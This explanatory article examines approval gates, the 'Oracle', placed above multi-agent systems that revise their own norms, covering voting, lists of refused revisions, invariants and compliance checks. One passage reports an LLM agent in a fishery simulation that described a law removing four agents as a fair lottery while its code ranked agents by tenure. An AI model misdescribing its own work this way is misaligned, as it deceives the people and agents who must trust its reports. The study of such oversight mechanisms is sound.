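# Approval gates for machine-generated rules: how an outside authority vets rule changes proposed by a collective

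## Why place an approver above a group that writes its own rules

An approval gate is a requirement that an outside authority approve a group's change to its own rules before the change takes effect. The group may consist of people, software, or people who draft with software. The outside authority, called the approver, may be a program that runs a check, an official, a committee, or a public body. A town whose by-laws need a minister's signature has such a gate. Researchers who study multi-agent systems (collections of programs that act with some independence in a shared environment) have built gates for programs that revise their own rules.

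Machine-written rules now come from three sources. In symbolic learning, a program searches for logical rules that fit examples of behaviour. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) uses this method to obtain social norms that a person can read. Agents built on language models can write rules in ordinary sentences. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), such agents proposed a group norm each round and voted on which to adopt, with no approver. Officials have also begun to draft ordinances and regulations with AI tools.

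### The terms, in a building with two rooms

A norm is an explicit rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action in stated conditions. *Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) gives a few norms for a toy building. An agent that is not in any room may enter one, and an agent inside a room may leave it. Each room has a maximum capacity, and the system records a violation when occupancy exceeds it. The system does not block entry, so a third agent can still walk into a room for two.

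The normative system, also called an institution in the literature, is the full set of norms in force in a group, together with the rules for how they apply. In the toy building, one such rule counts the physical event of entering as the official event of arriving, and another marks the agent that has arrived as being in the room. Neither rule obliges anyone to do anything, but without them there would be no way to tell how full a room is, so the capacity norm could not be applied.

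In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) say that every norm revision adds a norm, deletes one, broadens one or narrows one. They tried all four edits in the building.

| Edit | Example in the rooms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | Strike the rule that gives the first agent into an empty room an "early bird" violation | Early arrivals stop collecting violations |
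| Add a rule | Supply the missing rule that an agent which arrives in a room counts as being in it | The system can track who is where |
| Add a condition | A room over its maximum is in violation, but only if no meeting is going on there | The capacity limit covers fewer situations |
| Remove a condition | Arrival ends an agent's permission to enter; strike the extra condition, never true on arrival, that had kept this rule from applying | A dead rule comes into use |

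An approver cannot tell from the type of edit whether agents will end up freer, because adding a condition loosens a prohibition but tightens a permission. Different edits can also resolve the same complaint. If an agent receives a violation for joining a meeting in a full room, an exception for meetings would satisfy the agent, but so would removing the capacity limit. Choosing between them requires knowing what the limit is for.

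Approving a rule also differs from approving an action. If eight agents each visit two rooms and a supervisor approves every entry, the supervisor makes sixteen decisions, and a mistake puts one agent too many in one room, once. If the supervisor approves the meeting exception instead, it makes one decision before any of the entries the exception will govern. If that decision is wrong, the error recurs whenever a meeting overfills a room, until somebody notices and repeals the exception. The total harm from a bad rule is roughly the harm of one bad application multiplied by the number of applications before repeal, and the approver can only guess at both figures.

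Rules are also harder to judge than actions because agents that plan ahead change their behavior in response to rules, and because rules depend on each other. If agents can declare a meeting, an exception for meetings gives them a reason to declare more. When the experimenters removed the rule that marks an arriving agent as being in the room, other rules that used this fact also went wrong, and every agent kept running into the problem until the system changed.

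### Why rules change while the system runs

In the simplest arrangement, a designer sets the norms in advance, which researchers call offline synthesis, and the system needs no approval gate at run time because the norms never change. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, explain that some of the norms stop being useful when the environment changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the number of people allowed in a room depended on the restrictions in force that month. Designers also fail to foresee some of the states a system will reach, or what later agents will be able to do.

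Traditionally, a designer reads the logs of past runs, finds the problem and recommends a revision. Morris-Martin and colleagues call this manual process tedious and error-prone, and it works only if the designer recognises the problem in a very long text file.

Online synthesis automates the repair by creating or revising norms while the system is running. Most online methods use a central program that monitors the whole system and takes no input from the participants. One family of these methods examines the moment just before a conflict and forbids an action that an agent took at that moment. In the case of the meeting in the full room, the program would detect too many occupants and forbid the last entry, which would remove the conflict but also prevent the meeting.

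A program that observes the whole system can still miss that an agent's purpose was frustrated, because it records only a sequence of states and actions. An agent that walks into a room, incurs a violation and walks out leaves the same trace whether it was needed at a meeting or was wandering. The agent, however, can report what it expected to happen and why. Morris-Martin and colleagues add that a participant may well notice a bad situation developing long before an outside observer does. They also object in principle that existing methods revise norms to serve the system's goals, even where this stops individual agents from reaching their own.

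The procedures for managing rules can become outdated too. Yan (2026), in *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of MAS*, considers a system in which rule management has become a bottleneck, and suggests simplifying the procedure or distributing the work among the agents doing it. An approval gate is one of these procedures, so it could also be simplified or have its work distributed.

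Morris-Martin and colleagues draw their case for participation from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities look after shared resources. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out eight principles for institutions that do this, and the framework uses two of them: the people affected by rules should have a part in making them, and rules should fit local conditions. In the building, the agents who use the rooms can therefore ask for a change, and the limit should suit these rooms and this traffic. Ostrom's evidence came from human communities, though. Morris-Martin and colleagues believe her principles carry over to programs, whose goals a designer may have written, but their 2020 paper does not test this.

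Each participant sees very little of the system. An agent in room 1 cannot see the queue at room 2, and it usually lacks the history and background knowledge to draft a sound rule. The framework therefore assigns drafting to specialised agents, each of which is responsible for some of the participants and receives their requests. But each drafter still sees only the part of the system where its own participants are active, so it can produce a revision that is correct for them but wrong for the system as a whole.

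### Groups that decide by vote alone

When members of a group each see only part of a system, they can naturally remedy this by pooling what they see, without any outside authority. In *Robust Regulation Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013) built a two-level system for a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Ordinary agents pursue their own goals, while assistant agents above them each oversee one cluster and see part of the network. When an assistant notices a problem, it first looks for a stored solution to a similar case. If it finds none, it proposes a set of regulations, and all the assistants vote on each one. Regulations that win a majority take effect, but the assistants keep evaluating them and may update or remove them.

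Campos and colleagues report that this adaptation significantly improved the network's performance and coped with agents that broke the regulations, even though the system had no special means of enforcement. So a vote with no approver can work, but it matters who votes. The assistants' job was to look after the organisation's goals, and they kept checking the regulations they had adopted, so they already did much of what one might want an outside approver to do.

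*Self-governance by Transfiguration* (Riveret, Artikis and colleagues, 2014) goes further by giving every participant a vote. Its agents learn by trial and error whether to act with care or with negligence in a world where negligence can cause accidents. Each agent keeps a running value for each action, based on past payoffs, and turns these values into draft rules. Suppose that in a safe situation an agent values care at 4 and negligence at 2. It chooses between them with probabilities proportional to e⁴ and e², or about 0.88 for care and 0.12 for negligence. The entropy of these probabilities, which measures how undecided the agent is, is about 0.37. An agent drafts a rule only if its entropy is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this agent drafts a rule.

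The agent decides which rule to draft by comparing each action's value with the average, here 3. The score for obliging an action is its value minus the average, so obliging care scores 4 − 3 = 1. The score for prohibiting an action is the average minus its value, so prohibiting negligence scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent is equally likely to draft either rule. Every agent with a draft submits one, the most common submission becomes the motion, and all the agents vote on it. The penalty for breaking the new rule grows with the average score of the proposals. The central component only runs the ballot. The designers had to hard-code participation because a self-interested learner has no obvious reason to share its experience.

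The approach seemed workable in the simulations, but it had two weaknesses. First, agents may make rules at the wrong time. With a high threshold, they make rules before they have learned enough, and the rules may be poor, while with a low threshold they wait until they have so much experience that the rule no longer helps. Second, rules stall learning. A likely reason is that an agent that obeys a prohibition stops trying the forbidden action, so it can't find out that the action was harmless or has become so. The group would then have trouble discovering a mistaken rule, because the voters who would have to correct it have stopped collecting evidence against it.

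### What an approver should add

A vote can only combine what the voters know and care about. If one drafter sees room 1 and another sees room 2, the group can vote down a revision that suits the first room but ruins the second. But if all eight agents find the capacity limit a nuisance and none of them knows that it exists because of the fire exits, they will vote unanimously to remove it. Adding more voters of the same kind would not help.

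In the framework of Morris-Martin and colleagues, the drafting agents vote only on whether the agents in their care could carry out the action at issue under the new rules. Unlike the assistants in the file-sharing network, they do not vote on behalf of the system. The approver acts for the system and should refuse changes that damage its objectives, introduce conflicts or allow unwanted situations. Morris-Martin and colleagues had earlier identified other dangers that a majority could overlook. A long run of revisions, each reasonable, may leave the normative system unstable. The group may also be subject to the norms of a larger system, as the building is subject to a fire code, and a local change must not contradict them. Where a system deals directly with people or could do catastrophic harm, they suggest that a human should authorise the change, so that somebody is accountable for it.

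So far the case for an approver rests on design reasoning, not experimental results. The 2023 experiments all had an approver, so they cannot show how much worse a vote without one would have done. The file-sharing network managed without an approver.

It is also awkward to appeal to Ostrom for participation and then put an authority on top that can refuse whatever the participants agree on. The framework handles this by dividing the labour. Participants decide that something needs changing, the drafters write the change, and the approver only accepts or refuses it, so it cannot impose a rule that nobody below asked for. This limits the approver's power, though a group that meets enough refusals will presumably learn to propose only what passes. An approver also doesn't automatically understand the system's purpose better than the group does. Morris-Martin and colleagues concede that a human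 approver and the system may differ on the goals. Each may then have to prove the other wrong, and the system might need a further arbiter to avoid deadlock.

They call their approver the Oracle, and its job is to accept or reject a proposed set of norms. The word has two other technical meanings. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a question in one step, even one that no ordinary program can settle. On a blockchain, an oracle is a service that supplies programs with outside facts, such as a market price.

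## The Oracle in agent-directed norm synthesis

In a 2020 paper that reported no experiments, Morris-Martin and colleagues described the Oracle as the last step in a procedure for changing norms and assumed that it could inspect the whole system before deciding. In 2023 they published a working version that kept most of the procedure but used a much simpler Oracle, which checks whether a proposal is on a list of revisions to refuse.

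### From a complaint to a new norm

A participating agent starts the procedure by requesting a norm change. Morris-Martin and colleagues list four grounds for a request. The agent may have obeyed the norms and still ended up in a conflict. It may repeatedly find that breaking a norm is the rational choice. A norm may forbid an action that would achieve the agent's goal more efficiently. Or the agent may have thought of a norm that would benefit itself or the system, even though nothing has gone wrong.

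The request goes to the participant's synthesiser, the drafting agent that the system assigned to it on entry. In the 2020 design, a request gives the context and the reason, plus a draft norm if the participant can write one. In the 2023 version, it gives the action the participant attempted, the result, the result it expected and why. For the meeting in the full room, the participant reports that it tried to enter the room, that this resulted in a capacity violation, and that it expected no violation because of the meeting.

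A synthesiser handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. It first rejects those that call for no action, such as a complaint about something that no rule change could or should fix, and informs the sender. This filter is also a gate, since a complaint rejected here never reaches the other synthesisers or the Oracle. Morris-Martin and colleagues also consider a gentler arrangement, in which an intermediate service comments on the complaint and the participant then decides whether to file it.

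The synthesiser then drafts a norm, or checks the one the participant supplied, using the request, its knowledge of the domain and what it can observe of the environment. If the participant complained about a conflict, the new norm should prevent it when agents follow the norm. If the participant suggested an improvement, the norm should help agents reach their goals more efficiently or keep the system in acceptable states more of the time.

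In the 2020 design, the synthesiser posts its draft on a discussion board that only synthesisers can read. Morris-Martin and colleagues considered letting participants read the board too, but participants would then need to be able to follow the arguments, and the framework is meant to admit simple agents. The drafter defends its norm, and the other synthesisers point out conflicts or effects on their own agents. If this changes the text, the drafter must make sure that the norm still answers the original request. The synthesisers then decide by discussion, by consensus or by a vote with a threshold fixed beforehand. If they reject the draft, the participant is told, perhaps with reasons, and can submit a better request.

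A draft that survives goes to the Oracle, which accepts or rejects it and informs the synthesisers. If the change is accepted, the synthesisers tell all the participants. They can broadcast it, post it where agents will check, or tell a few agents who tell others, though word of mouth may not reach everyone in time.

Approval puts the norm into the normative system, but each participant still decides whether to follow it. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that if a large share of the agents violate the new norm, the system may need to re-evaluate and perhaps remove it, but they do not assign this job to anyone.

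### Why they wanted an Oracle

The synthesisers check a draft for conflicts with the existing norms before it reaches the Oracle. The Oracle deals with the dangers that they cannot easily see, so Morris-Martin and colleagues assume that it has access to the entire state of the system.

Repeated revision can make norms unstable. Suppose agents in a hurry ask for a higher limit on room 1, and agents bothered by the crowd ask for a lower one. If each request succeeds in turn, the limit goes up and down all week, and every participant has to learn the new number each time. Although each revision would answer a real complaint, an Oracle that could see the sequence of changes would have grounds to refuse the next one.

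The synthesisers check a draft only against the building's own norms, so the Oracle has to look for conflicts with a governing system such as the fire code. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that automated techniques already exist for finding and resolving conflicts between two levels of norms.

The framework aims to reduce or eliminate the human work of revising norms, except where the stakes require a person to authorise each change. In those cases, the Oracle could recommend a decision, which a human would have to accept before the change took effect. *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, 2020) also describes the Oracle as a decision system that can be automated or under human control.

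The person may, however, understand the system's goals differently from the system itself, so Morris-Martin and colleagues foresaw a need for arbitration. Suppose the building's software measures success by whether every agent has visited both rooms, while the safety officer who signs off on rule changes wants people to be able to get out quickly in a fire. The meeting exception is then an improvement by the software's measure but a hazard by the officer's, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Giving the officer the last word would settle the dispute, but wrongly if the officer has misunderstood what the building is for.

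### How the 2023 system rewrites a rule

Morris-Martin and colleagues built the 2023 system from three existing tools. They wrote the norms in InstAL, a language for specifying institutions. An InstAL rule can make a fact true or false when an event occurs. For example, when an agent arrives in a room, it becomes true that the agent is in the room. A rule can also make a fact true for exactly as long as certain other facts are true. They defined the capacity violation this way, so it appears when the room is too full and disappears when enough agents have left. InstAL translates the rules into a logic program, and a solver works out the state of the institution after each action.

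The agents run in JASON, a platform for programming agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. After every action, the JASON environment updates the institution, informs the acting agent and stores the new state. Whenever the norms change, it also records the time and the complete new text. This history would be useful to an approver worried about instability, but Morris-Martin and colleagues do not say that the Oracle uses it.

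XHAIL, a learning system, generates the revisions. It takes a set of logical rules and some examples, and searches for changes that make the rules fit the examples. The examples are facts that should hold and facts that should not, which the software extracts from a trace. The trace records the state in which the disputed action took place and up to three consecutive states on either side. XHAIL may alter only the rules that the experimenters have marked as open to revision.

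De Vos illustrates this with the "early bird" rule, which has three conditions. The software first rewrites the rule so that XHAIL can remove any of the conditions or add an exception to the whole rule. It also supplies an example in which the violation must not occur. XHAIL returns an exception with no conditions, so the rule never applies, and the software translates this back into InstAL as a deletion.

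The deliberation is much simpler than in the 2020 design, with no discussion board and no argument. Each of the other synthesisers simulates the disputed action for one of its own agents under the proposed rules, then votes. If a majority of them vote yes, the draft goes to the Oracle. The experiments had only two synthesisers, so this majority was a single vote.

### Four experiments

Morris-Martin and colleagues ran each experiment eight times, using two rooms, eight participants, two synthesisers, an Oracle and a coordinating agent. The participants' goal was to visit both rooms, and they never broke a norm deliberately. When one encountered a violation, it attributed the violation to the rules, left the room, sent a request and waited for a reply. The experimenters put a fault into the rules each time and knew which repair they were looking for.

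| Fault in the rules | Repair | Successful runs | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrivals get a violation | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 | XHAIL found no solution in two runs |
| No rule marks an arriving agent as being in the room | Add the rule | 5 of 8 | In three runs some searches never finished, and the experimenters stopped them by hand |
| The capacity limit ignores meetings | Add an exception | 8 of 8 | Some drafts deleted the limit, and the Oracle refused them |
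| Early arrivals get a violation, and another rule contains an impossible condition | Delete the early-bird rule and the condition in one revision | 8 of 8 | None reported |

Missing information caused all five failures. A synthesiser has access only to the states in which its own agents act. To learn what a disputed action did, it needs the state in which the action happened and the next one, so the agents acting in both states must be its own. If the next state is missing, XHAIL has no record of the action's effect. It may then find nothing, produce a draft that the Oracle rejects, or occasionally search without end.

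A rough calculation shows how often this might happen. Suppose each synthesiser looks after four of the eight participants, one agent acts at a time, and the next to act is equally likely to be any of the other seven. The chance that it has the same synthesiser is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The chance that at least one of five independent requests has a usable trace is 1 − (4/7)⁵, or about 94 per cent. This fits the remark by Morris-Martin and colleagues that in a running system a similar request will very likely recur and succeed. If forty participants share ten synthesisers, still four to each, the two chances drop to 3/39, or about 8 per cent, and about 33 per cent.

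Morris-Martin and colleagues first gave the synthesisers global knowledge, meaning the data on every agent. Much of this data was irrelevant and slowed the revisions considerably, while partial knowledge mostly led to the same results. They therefore switched to partial knowledge, accepting some failures in exchange for speed.

The two experiments reached their perfect scores differently. In the capacity experiment, the agents kept running into the problem, and at least one revision in each run was right. In the experiment with two faults, every revision succeeded, but the experimenters had adjusted the agents so that only the first ones into a room would notice the second fault and would report both together.

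Altogether, 27 of the 32 runs ended with the intended repair. This figure mostly measures how well XHAIL can find a repair from a partial trace. In the first two experiments, runs failed because XHAIL did not produce a revision, so the Oracle had nothing to decide. The Oracle's refusals appear only in the results of the capacity experiment, and Morris-Martin and colleagues do not report how many there were.

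### The capacity rule, step by step

The original rule, without the mark that opens it to revision, looks like this in InstAL:

```
capacityExceededViol(L) when
    occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y);
```

L is a room, X the number of agents in it and Y the maximum. The violation holds whenever X is greater than Y. De Vos traces the rule through a room with a maximum of one. When the first agent enters, X is 1 and there is no violation. When the second enters, X is 2 and the violation appears. In the experiment, the second agent would then leave and send a request. Morris-Martin and colleagues gave the rooms in the experiment maximums of two and one so that eight agents would run into the problem early.

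Suppose a meeting was going on. The request gives XHAIL an example in which the violation should not have occurred. Adding an exception for meetings and deleting the rule would both fit this example. To choose between them, XHAIL would also need an example of an overfull room with no meeting, where the violation should remain, but a short, partial trace may not contain one. This probably explains the deletions, which Morris-Martin and colleagues attribute to insufficient examples.

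The vote among synthesisers does not prevent the capacity rule from being deleted. The other synthesiser checks whether one of its agents could enter the room successfully under the proposed rules, and without the capacity rule it could. A draft goes to the Oracle only after a favourable vote, so the deletions that the Oracle refused must all have passed this check.

After a refusal, the revision task ends and the old rule stays in force. The agents try again, and some of them now get into a room without trouble because others have left. The rest run into the same violation and send new requests with new traces. Eventually one of these leads to a draft that the Oracle accepts:

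```
capacityExceededViol(L) when
    occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y),
    not meeting(L);
```

Under the revised rule, if two agents are in a room for one during a meeting, X is still bigger than Y, but the last condition is false, so there is no violation. Without a meeting, the rule works as before. The refusals preserved the limit for ordinary use until the agents proposed a narrower revision, which the vote could not have done.

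The accepted rule is still quite permissive because it removes the limit for meetings altogether, when a higher limit might have been enough. All eight agents can enter a room meant for one without a violation, as long as a meeting is going on. Morris-Martin and colleagues had pandemic restrictions in mind, which they thought special circumstances might override. But if the limit exists because of the fire exits, holding a meeting does not make a crowd of eight any safer.

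### What a list of refusals can do

In the 2023 paper, the Oracle has the same broad duties as before but carries them out by consulting a record of revisions it will not accept. Morris-Martin and colleagues do not list any entries from this record or explain how the Oracle matches a proposal against them. They also do not say that it examines the current state, earlier revisions or the norms of a governing system, all of which the 2020 Oracle was supposed to take into account.

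Compared with an approver that can see everything, a list takes little effort to consult and gives the same answer every time, and people can read it in advance. It can also prevent a rule's deletion while leaving the rule open to revision, which the marks for revisable rules cannot do alone. If the experimenters had left the capacity rule unmarked, XHAIL could not have deleted it or added the exception. With the rule marked and its deletion on the list, XHAIL could add the exception but not delete the rule.

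A list of refusals has a weakness: somebody has to anticipate each bad revision, and runtime revision exists largely because designers cannot foresee every situation. The list still requires less foresight than predicting every situation would. A designer who knows about the fire exits can forbid deletion of the capacity rule without guessing which agents will complain about it, or why.

Even then, a revision can have the effect of a deletion. In the last experiment, the experimenters disabled a rule by adding a condition that could never be true. If a draft did the same to the capacity rule, no room would ever violate it again, yet the draft would only add a condition, as the accepted meeting exception did. An Oracle that only searched the list for the word "delete" would miss this, but one that compared effects might catch it.

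A list of single revisions also misses damage that builds up gradually. Suppose that after the exception for meetings, the group adopts one for agents waiting for a meeting, and then one for agents that have just left a meeting. If none of these is on the list, all pass, and the limit hardly applies to anyone. Morris-Martin and colleagues call the general problem "runaway-loop revisions" and suggest that a human in the loop or other oversight could prevent it. They also allow for a better author of the list, such as a learning agent or another institution with a governing role, or for a higher-order institution that replaces the list-based Oracle entirely.

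### Conditions the experiments left out

All the participants in the experiments, including the synthesisers, were honest. A hostile agent could wait for a meeting, deliberately overfill the room and then complain, to obtain an exception it could exploit later. The synthesisers would treat this complaint like any other request. The experiments also did not test what happens if a synthesiser deliberately drafts a harmful norm or votes to help a particular agent.

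No human acted as the approver, so the problem of differing goals that Morris-Martin and colleagues raised in 2020 could not come up. A human would also have needed time to read the drafts, and the agents that asked for a change would have had to wait.

XHAIL can become very slow or stop responding as the number of possible revisions grows, so Morris-Martin and colleagues kept their experiments small. They used few agents, marked the revisable rules by hand and restricted each search to facts and events connected with the disputed action. A large institution would have many more interacting rules, and somebody would have to decide which ones could be revised.

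The experiments also do not measure how often an Oracle approves harmful changes (false approvals) or blocks beneficial ones (false rejections). To estimate either rate, the experimenters would have had to send the Oracle a mixture of good and bad proposals, including some that the author of the list had not expected. Instead, they had a particular repair in mind each time and reported whether the system arrived at it. The refused deletions show that the Oracle can block a bad draft that somebody has anticipated, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

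### Later work

Researchers have since paid little attention to how the Oracle should decide. *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems*, the thesis for which Morris-Martin received her PhD from the University of Bath in June 2024, reports that the framework can produce norms that resolve the conflicts agents raise. Its abstract credits the synthesisers with making decentralised revision possible and does not mention the Oracle. Her two research questions in 2020 were whether agents with local knowledge could write appropriate norms, and whether norms written for individual participants would suit the whole system. The Oracle bears on the second question, but she already planned to concentrate on how norms are drafted.

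In her 2025 talk, De Vos still included the Oracle as the boundary of the revision process. She listed self-governance, the evolution and history of norms, and how agents internalise them as future work. A usable history of norms would help an approver notice the capacity limit being gradually loosened, though she did not propose it for that purpose.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, set out a research agenda for systems in which people and software agents act together. They want organisations to revise norms that no longer match their members' values. The 2020 Oracle was meant to handle several of the open problems they describe. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if they change too fast, members can no longer coordinate. An organisation that keeps adjusting its norms to its members' preferences may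 also end up serving passing or eccentric demands. Ajmeri and colleagues ask for methods to tune the feedback between norms and values to prevent both runaway change and stagnation.

They also ask for deliberation that is fair, transparent to those affected and robust to manipulation, which the 2023 experiments did not attempt. In the process they envisage, an organisation diagnoses a misalignment, generates candidate revisions, deliberates and then implements the result without a separate approval step.

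## What the approver checks, and what the checks miss

The Oracle in the 2023 experiments compared each proposal with a list of revisions to refuse. An approver can also examine what a proposed rule would do. It can check whether the result would break a fixed condition, check whether the rule conflicts with higher-level norms that bind the group, apply the rule to past behaviour, and run it on a copy of the system.

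### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that no approved change may break. Suppose the building's designers require that six or more agents in one room always produce a violation. An approver that enforced this would reject deleting the capacity rule, disabling it with an impossible condition, or adding the unlimited exception for meetings that the Oracle accepted. Raising the limit to five during meetings would pass. The designers would not have to foresee any of these drafts, because the invariant applies to the outcome, whatever the edit.

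Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a working checker of this kind for GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery. Five agents built on language models share a lake and write laws for it in the programming language Python. A law can change how much each agent may catch, move resources between the agents' savings and a common treasury, set penalties, or remove agents from the group. The checker runs each proposed law on a copy of the current state and applies these conditions:

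- The law may use only basic functions, mathematics and random numbers, and it must finish within a time limit.
- It may change only the fields that the experimenter has opened to change.
- Changes to savings and treasury must add up to zero, so that no law creates or destroys resources.
- An agent's catch limit plus its savings may not fall below the seven units it needs to survive a round.
- The treasury may not go below zero, the penalty rate must lie between 0 and 1, and the maximum number of agents must be at least one.
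- At least one agent must remain in the group.

The checker rejects any law that breaks a condition and returns the reason to the author, who has up to two attempts to repair it. The agents then vote on the valid laws. An adopted law runs again every round, and the checker applies the same conditions each time. If the law now breaks one, the checker corrects or reverses the change and notifies all the agents.

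These conditions keep the accounts in order, but they hardly limit what the agents may do to one another. A law that removes four of the five agents is valid, and in one run the agents adopted such a law by three votes to two. The agent that wrote it, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had described the selection as a fair lottery, but Rehm points out that the code ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game. No invariant required the description to match the code.

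More invariants would close some of these gaps, but each one also rules out changes that the group might need. In the poorest version of the fishery, for example, the lake can feed only four agents. Under a humane-sounding invariant against removing anyone, somebody would starve unless the group had saved enough beforehand.

### Norms from a higher level

Checking a proposal against higher, outside norms is hard because those norms are usually more abstract than the proposed rules. A fire code may require that people can leave a building quickly, while the building's own rules cover only rooms, numbers and meetings.

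*Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) bridges this gap with "counts-as" rules, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. One example is the building's rule that entering a room counts as arriving there. A chain of these rules can connect a detailed regulation to a vague principle.

King and colleagues' main example is the European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required member states to make communications providers store data about people's communications, such as the time and place of a phone call, for between 6 and 24 months. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a much more abstract rule, which prohibits unfair processing of personal data. In the formal version, storing data about a person's communications counts as storing personal data. Doing this without the person's consent counts as non-consensual processing,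 which King and colleagues treat as unfair. The directive therefore requires processing that the Charter prohibits, and the program reports a conflict. The European Court of Justice annulled the real directive in 2014 because it did not comply with the Charter.

The United Kingdom had implemented the directive in 2009 through regulations that complied with it, including a retention period within the permitted range. But the directive itself violated the Charter. An approver that checked the British regulations only against the directive, the level immediately above them, would have approved them.

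To run this check, an approver needs formal versions of both sets of norms, the counts-as rules that link them, and a situation to test. The check then reports whether the lower norms comply in that situation, but it can miss a violation if a counts-as rule is missing. King and colleagues explain that data is "personal" only if some rule makes it so, whereas grass can be wet for reasons no rule mentions. If the person who formalised the Charter had forgotten to link storage without consent to unfair processing, the program would have given the same result as if the lower norms complied.

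King and colleagues show that their program computes what their formal framework defines. This can't guarantee that the counts-as rules capture what the Charter means, since its drafters deliberately left it open to interpretation. In the building, a person would likewise have to decide whether eight agents in a room meant for one count as an obstructed exit. A program can then apply that decision to every later proposal.

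### Recorded behaviour

An approver can also check how a proposed rule would have judged recorded behaviour. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for revising norms this way when nobody can write the system's goal as a norm. The example is a simulated ten-kilometre stretch of highway whose operator wants low emissions and short journeys, but the norms can regulate only speed and the distance between vehicles.

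The system records each journey as a trace, a sequence of ten states, one per kilometre. A separate evaluator, which may be a person or a program, labels each trace good or bad. In the experiments, a journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds, the time the trip takes at 80 km/h, and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. The revision program received the labels but not these criteria.

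Each norm has a condition that starts it, a state it prohibits and a deadline that ends it. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. An ideal norm would forbid every bad journey and no good one. The program broadens or narrows any of the three parts, then picks the version with the highest accuracy, meaning the share of journeys it classifies correctly.

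Selecting norms by accuracy can hide a choice that an approver might want to make. With six good and six bad journeys on record, a norm that allows five of the good ones and forbids four of the bad ones is right about nine of the twelve, or 75 per cent. A stricter norm that allows only two good journeys but forbids all six bad ones is right about eight, or 67 per cent. The program would choose the first, but an approver worried about serious harm might prefer the second. Dell'Anna and colleagues allow for other measures where one kind of error is more serious than the other.

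*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues) reports 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly generated norm. When the revision program could both tighten and loosen the norm, average accuracy rose from 54 to 78 per cent. Across the wider set of experiments, the average improvement was about 30 per cent on the journeys used for the revision but only about 13 per cent on other journeys. An approver should therefore test a proposal on records that the drafters did not have, or the proposal will look better than it is.

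The method assumes the labels are correct, so if the evaluator looks only at emissions and travel time, a norm that encourages dangerous overtaking can still score well. The records also show only how vehicles behaved under the old norm. A car that kept to 70 km/h because of the limit might do 120 without it, and replaying the old journey would not reveal this.

### Why finding a rule is harder than checking one

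*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding a norm that classifies every recorded trace correctly is an NP-complete problem, and so is finding such a norm within a given number of edits of an existing one. A computer can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

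The search can become very large because each of the three parts of a norm picks out a set of states. If ten different states appear in the records, each part has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible norms. With twenty states there are 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. A good algorithm need not try them all, but the proof makes it very unlikely that any shortcut always works.

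The proof converts an NP-complete logic puzzle into a set of traces. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to set the variables so that every clause holds. Dell'Anna and colleagues choose the traces so that any norm that fits them must take effect in a state s and prohibit a later state t, unless a deadline state comes between them. Each variable has a yes state and a no state, and the traces force exactly one of the two to be a deadline. Each clause becomes a good trace. For "A or B or not C", the trace runs from s through A-yes, B-yes and C-no to t. The norm allows this trace only if at least one of the three middle states is a deadline, which means the clause holds. A norm that fits all the traces therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

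Starting from an existing norm doesn't make the problem easier. With a fixed vocabulary, the distance between any two norms has a maximum. If a revision can be that far from the original, every norm is allowed, so the task is the same as finding a norm from scratch.

This result is mostly good for an automated approver, because the drafters do the hard work of finding a norm and the approver can test it against the record in time proportional to the record's length. But if the approver also had to certify that the proposal is the smallest edit that would work, it would have to search through every smaller edit to rule it out. It would be more practical to let anyone who objects submit a smaller edit that also fits, since the approver could check that quickly. The result also concerns the worst case, and an approver may well manage an exhaustive search when a system has few states.

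An approver should not insist on a perfect fit, because sometimes no norm of this form can achieve one. In an example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, a good trace passes through three states in order, and a bad trace does the same but stays in the first state for an extra step. A norm of this form cannot count steps, so any that forbids the bad trace also forbids the good one. Their 2022 program therefore looks for a better norm rather than a perfect one.

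### Dry runs

In a dry run, the approver executes a proposed rule on a copy of the system and gets a list of what changed. The approver needs a rule that a machine can execute and a state to start from, but no labels or formal version of a higher law. A dry run can reveal effects that a reader of the rule's text would miss. In the fishery, the checker does a dry run of every proposal, and the voters see the result.

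Each of Rehm's simulations lasts up to twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can lose half its fish each round and recover. Each agent needs seven units a round, and if its catch and savings fall short, it starves and leaves the game permanently. Rehm compared three lakes. In the abundant one, capacity stays at 100, so the agents can take 50 units a round, and they need only 35. In the second, capacity falls to 65, and all five agents can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. In the third, it falls to 56, which allows a catch of 28, enough to feed four agents.

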